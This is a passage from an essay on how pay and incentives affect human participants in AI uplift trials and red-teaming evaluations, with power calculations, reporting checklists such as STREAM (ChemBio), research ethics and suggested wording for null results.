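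Participants also have to believe the draw is real. Gneezy describes an experiment by Jamison, Karlan and Schechter in which people who learned that researchers had deceived them were less likely to return, and many who did return behaved differently. An organiser who runs repeated evaluations on the same platform should hold every draw as promised and publish the payments.

### A worked example

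Suppose that participants score from 0 to 100 on a task and that scores within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points. An evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between people with and without AI. The number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 5² ≈ 250

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The 2 accounts for the chance error in both averages.

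To test whether higher pay changes that difference by 5 points, the evaluator needs four groups, one with AI and one without at each pay level. The result now includes chance errors from four averages instead of two, so the 2 in the calculation becomes a 4 and each group needs about 500 people.

| Goal | People in each group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a 5-point difference between two groups | 250 | 500 |
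| Detect a 5-point change in that difference between low and high pay | 500 | 2,000 |
| Detect a 2.5-point change | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Show that any change is smaller than 5 points | 550 | 2,200 |
| Detect a 5-point change under a 0.5% significance standard | 850 | 3,400 |

The fourth row gives the numbers for an equivalence test, assuming that pay has no effect at all. An evaluator would need such a test before saying that pay doesn't matter. The last row uses the stricter standard that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new claims about the effects of AI.

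Few uplift studies have nearly this many participants. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run such studies. The 16 studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. In this example, a trial with 110 people could reliably detect a difference of about 11 points between two groups. If the same people were split into four groups, the trial could reliably detect a change due to pay only if it was at least 21 points.

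A baseline test can reduce the number of people a trial needs. If people take a similar test before the trial and their scores correlate at 0.7 with their final scores, adjusting for the earlier scores removes about half the variance. The four-group trial then needs about 1,000 people instead of 2,000. If the organiser varies only human persuaders' pay, two groups of 250 are enough to detect a 5-point effect.

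Bounding can also settle a decision with fewer people. Suppose a developer will add safeguards if uplift reaches 20 points, and runs a low-paying and a high-paying trial with 250 people in each of the four groups. Uplift is 8 points in the low-paying trial and 11 in the high-paying one, each with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. These results can't show whether pay caused the 3-point difference. But even the higher range ends at 14.5, below the threshold, so the developer would make the same decision at either level of pay. If the high-paying trial had found 18 points, its range would have included 20 and the decision would still be unsettled.

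Offering high stakes to only a few randomly chosen people makes the estimate less precise. With 50 people in the high-stakes group and 450 on a flat fee, the smallest effect a single comparison could reliably detect is about 8 points, rather than 5 with two equal groups. That may be enough to show that an evaluation badly underestimated what people can do, but not to rule out a moderate effect.

### What checklists ask about pay

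*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical or biological capabilities, makes the most specific published request for information about incentives. It contains 28 criteria, each worth full, half or no credit. A report that compares a model with people can earn half credit for describing the test conditions if it gives the number of participants, their qualifications, the time they had and the resources they could use. For full credit, it must also explain how the organisers motivated people to do well, how long a typical question took and whether there were signs of poor motivation.

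*STREAM (ChemBio)* includes an invented example of good reporting. Fifteen experts earn $200 an hour and can receive a bonus of $50, $100 or $200 depending on their score. Afterwards, 14 of them rate their effort at least eight out of ten. The description is clear, but the largest bonus equals only one hour's pay, and participants may exaggerate how hard they tried. The standard covers the quality of a test's reporting, not its design, so a developer that paid a flat fee could also earn full credit.

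The first version of the standard mainly covers tests in which a model answers a fixed set of questions, so its checks may need changes for red teaming and uplift trials. None of the 33 guidelines for AI trials is specifically about pay, but they recommend measuring motivation before the trial and effort during it. The guidelines are new, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

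Current reports often leave out much simpler details. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks that test how well models understand images. Of the 49 that included human results, only one gave the time limit for the people taking the test. The audit recorded 14 kinds of information, including recruitment, but not pay. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the *STREAM (ChemBio)* criteria. It found noticeable gaps and recommended more detail about how developers got the best performance out of their models. Reports that use human scores as the standard of comparison should give the same detail about how they got the best performance out of people.

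Kaur and colleagues offer a template that covers the purpose of the incentives, the base rate, the maximum bonus, the rule for earning it, and the average and median amounts people received. This information can fit in a few lines, as in this invented example: "Participants earned $25 an hour plus $300 for each stage that a laboratory test confirmed, up to $900. The average bonus was $210 and the median was zero. Before starting, 92% correctly answered a question about how to earn it." The median shows that at least half of the participants earned no bonus, which readers could not tell from the average.

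### Cost, pressure and harmful incentives

Whether an organiser can afford to test the effect of pay depends on the task. An online persuasion study that spends £11 per person on fees and bonuses could run the 2,000-person trial for £22,000. Active Site's laboratory trial cost roughly $12,400 per person, so a trial with 2,000 people would cost about $25 million at that rate. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that laboratory uplift studies shouldn't rely on statistical power at all. In a laboratory, it makes more sense to offer a good bonus from the start than to test the effect of pay.

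Fitzgerald argues that the effect of stakes on one combination of intervention and outcome is relevant only to later experiments that use the same combination in similar conditions. By that argument, organisers could not test pay on cheaper computer tasks and apply the answer to laboratory work. An uplift trial that organisers repeat with each new model comes close to meeting his condition, so a single large test of pay might be worthwhile for such a trial. Its result would still need updating if newer models changed how much effort the task required.

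High pay can also pressure people to accept risks or stay in a study they want to leave. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) recommends fair pay based on local wages, extra compensation for risk and review by an ethics board. Extra compensation for risk is fair to someone who has already agreed to take it, but the offer may also persuade someone short of money to agree. One solution is to remove the risk and pay the large sum for success at a harmless task. People should receive a fair hourly fee whatever happens and keep it if they leave early. Penalties should come out of extra money that the organiser has added for the purpose, so that nobody earns less than a fair wage.

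Random bonuses also raise a fairness problem, because people doing the same work earn different amounts. Before people agree to take part, the organiser can tell them that bonuses vary. Topping up the smaller bonuses at the end would be fairer, but participants in the next study who hear about it may expect the same and ignore the amounts they are offered.

Some bonuses reward behaviour that would be wrong elsewhere, such as a persuader misleading a stranger or a red teamer producing abuse. The main protections are to tell receivers in advance that their partner may mislead them, correct false claims afterwards and repay anything they lost because of the deception. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* also recommends warning people who will see offensive content. Red teamers should earn their reward for reporting a flaw privately, so that they have no financial reason to publish it. Warning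 receivers can make the test less realistic, since someone who expects deception may be more careful than a real victim. Organisers should accept this, because otherwise they would harm people who did not agree to it.

The strongest practical objection to incentives is that organisers would do more good by spending the money on recruiting skilled people. Evidence from Google's bug hunters and the harassment experiments supports this for red teaming, and it is probably also true for human baselines meant to represent experts. But recruiting experts changes whose ability the evaluation measures. If the threat is a determined beginner, experts are the wrong participants, and the money would be better spent on a practice session and a bonus. If the threat is an expert, organisers should find experts first and then make sure they have a reason to try.

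### Wording a null result from a low-stakes test

An evaluator who finds no clear effect should say who took part, what they could earn and how large an effect the data cannot rule out. Suppose a trial with 250 novices in each group finds no clear uplift. The evaluator could write, "Among novices who earned $20 an hour over two days, with no bonus for success, average scores were 1 point higher with access to the model (95% confidence interval −2.5 to 4.5). The trial did not test people with more to gain or more time." This result would not support the broader claim that the model provides no uplift.

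*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* provides a template for wording results that names the population, the task, the comparison and the period. It also warns against extending a result to settings with substantially different incentives without further evidence. An evaluator who tested two levels of pay should report both results and the uncertainty in the difference between them. If the trial was too small to detect a plausible effect of pay, the report should give the smallest effect the trial could reliably have detected.

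For a red-team exercise, the evaluator should report the number of attackers, their experience, the hours they spent and the reward offered. Readers can get a fair idea of how hard people tried from "Forty crowdworkers found no serious flaw in two hours each, for a flat fee of $30", but not from "The model resisted red teaming".

A developer could also allow for participants' weak motivation by lowering the threshold at which it acts. For example, if its policy requires stronger safeguards at an uplift of 20 points, it could apply them at 15 when participants had no bonus for success. Developers would need trials that randomly vary pay to decide how large this margin should be, and neither Active Site nor the Scale AI and SecureBio researchers varied pay in this way. It is unclear whether any developer's safety framework includes such a margin. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to disclose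 how they motivated participants, but lets them decide how much weak motivation should change their conclusions.
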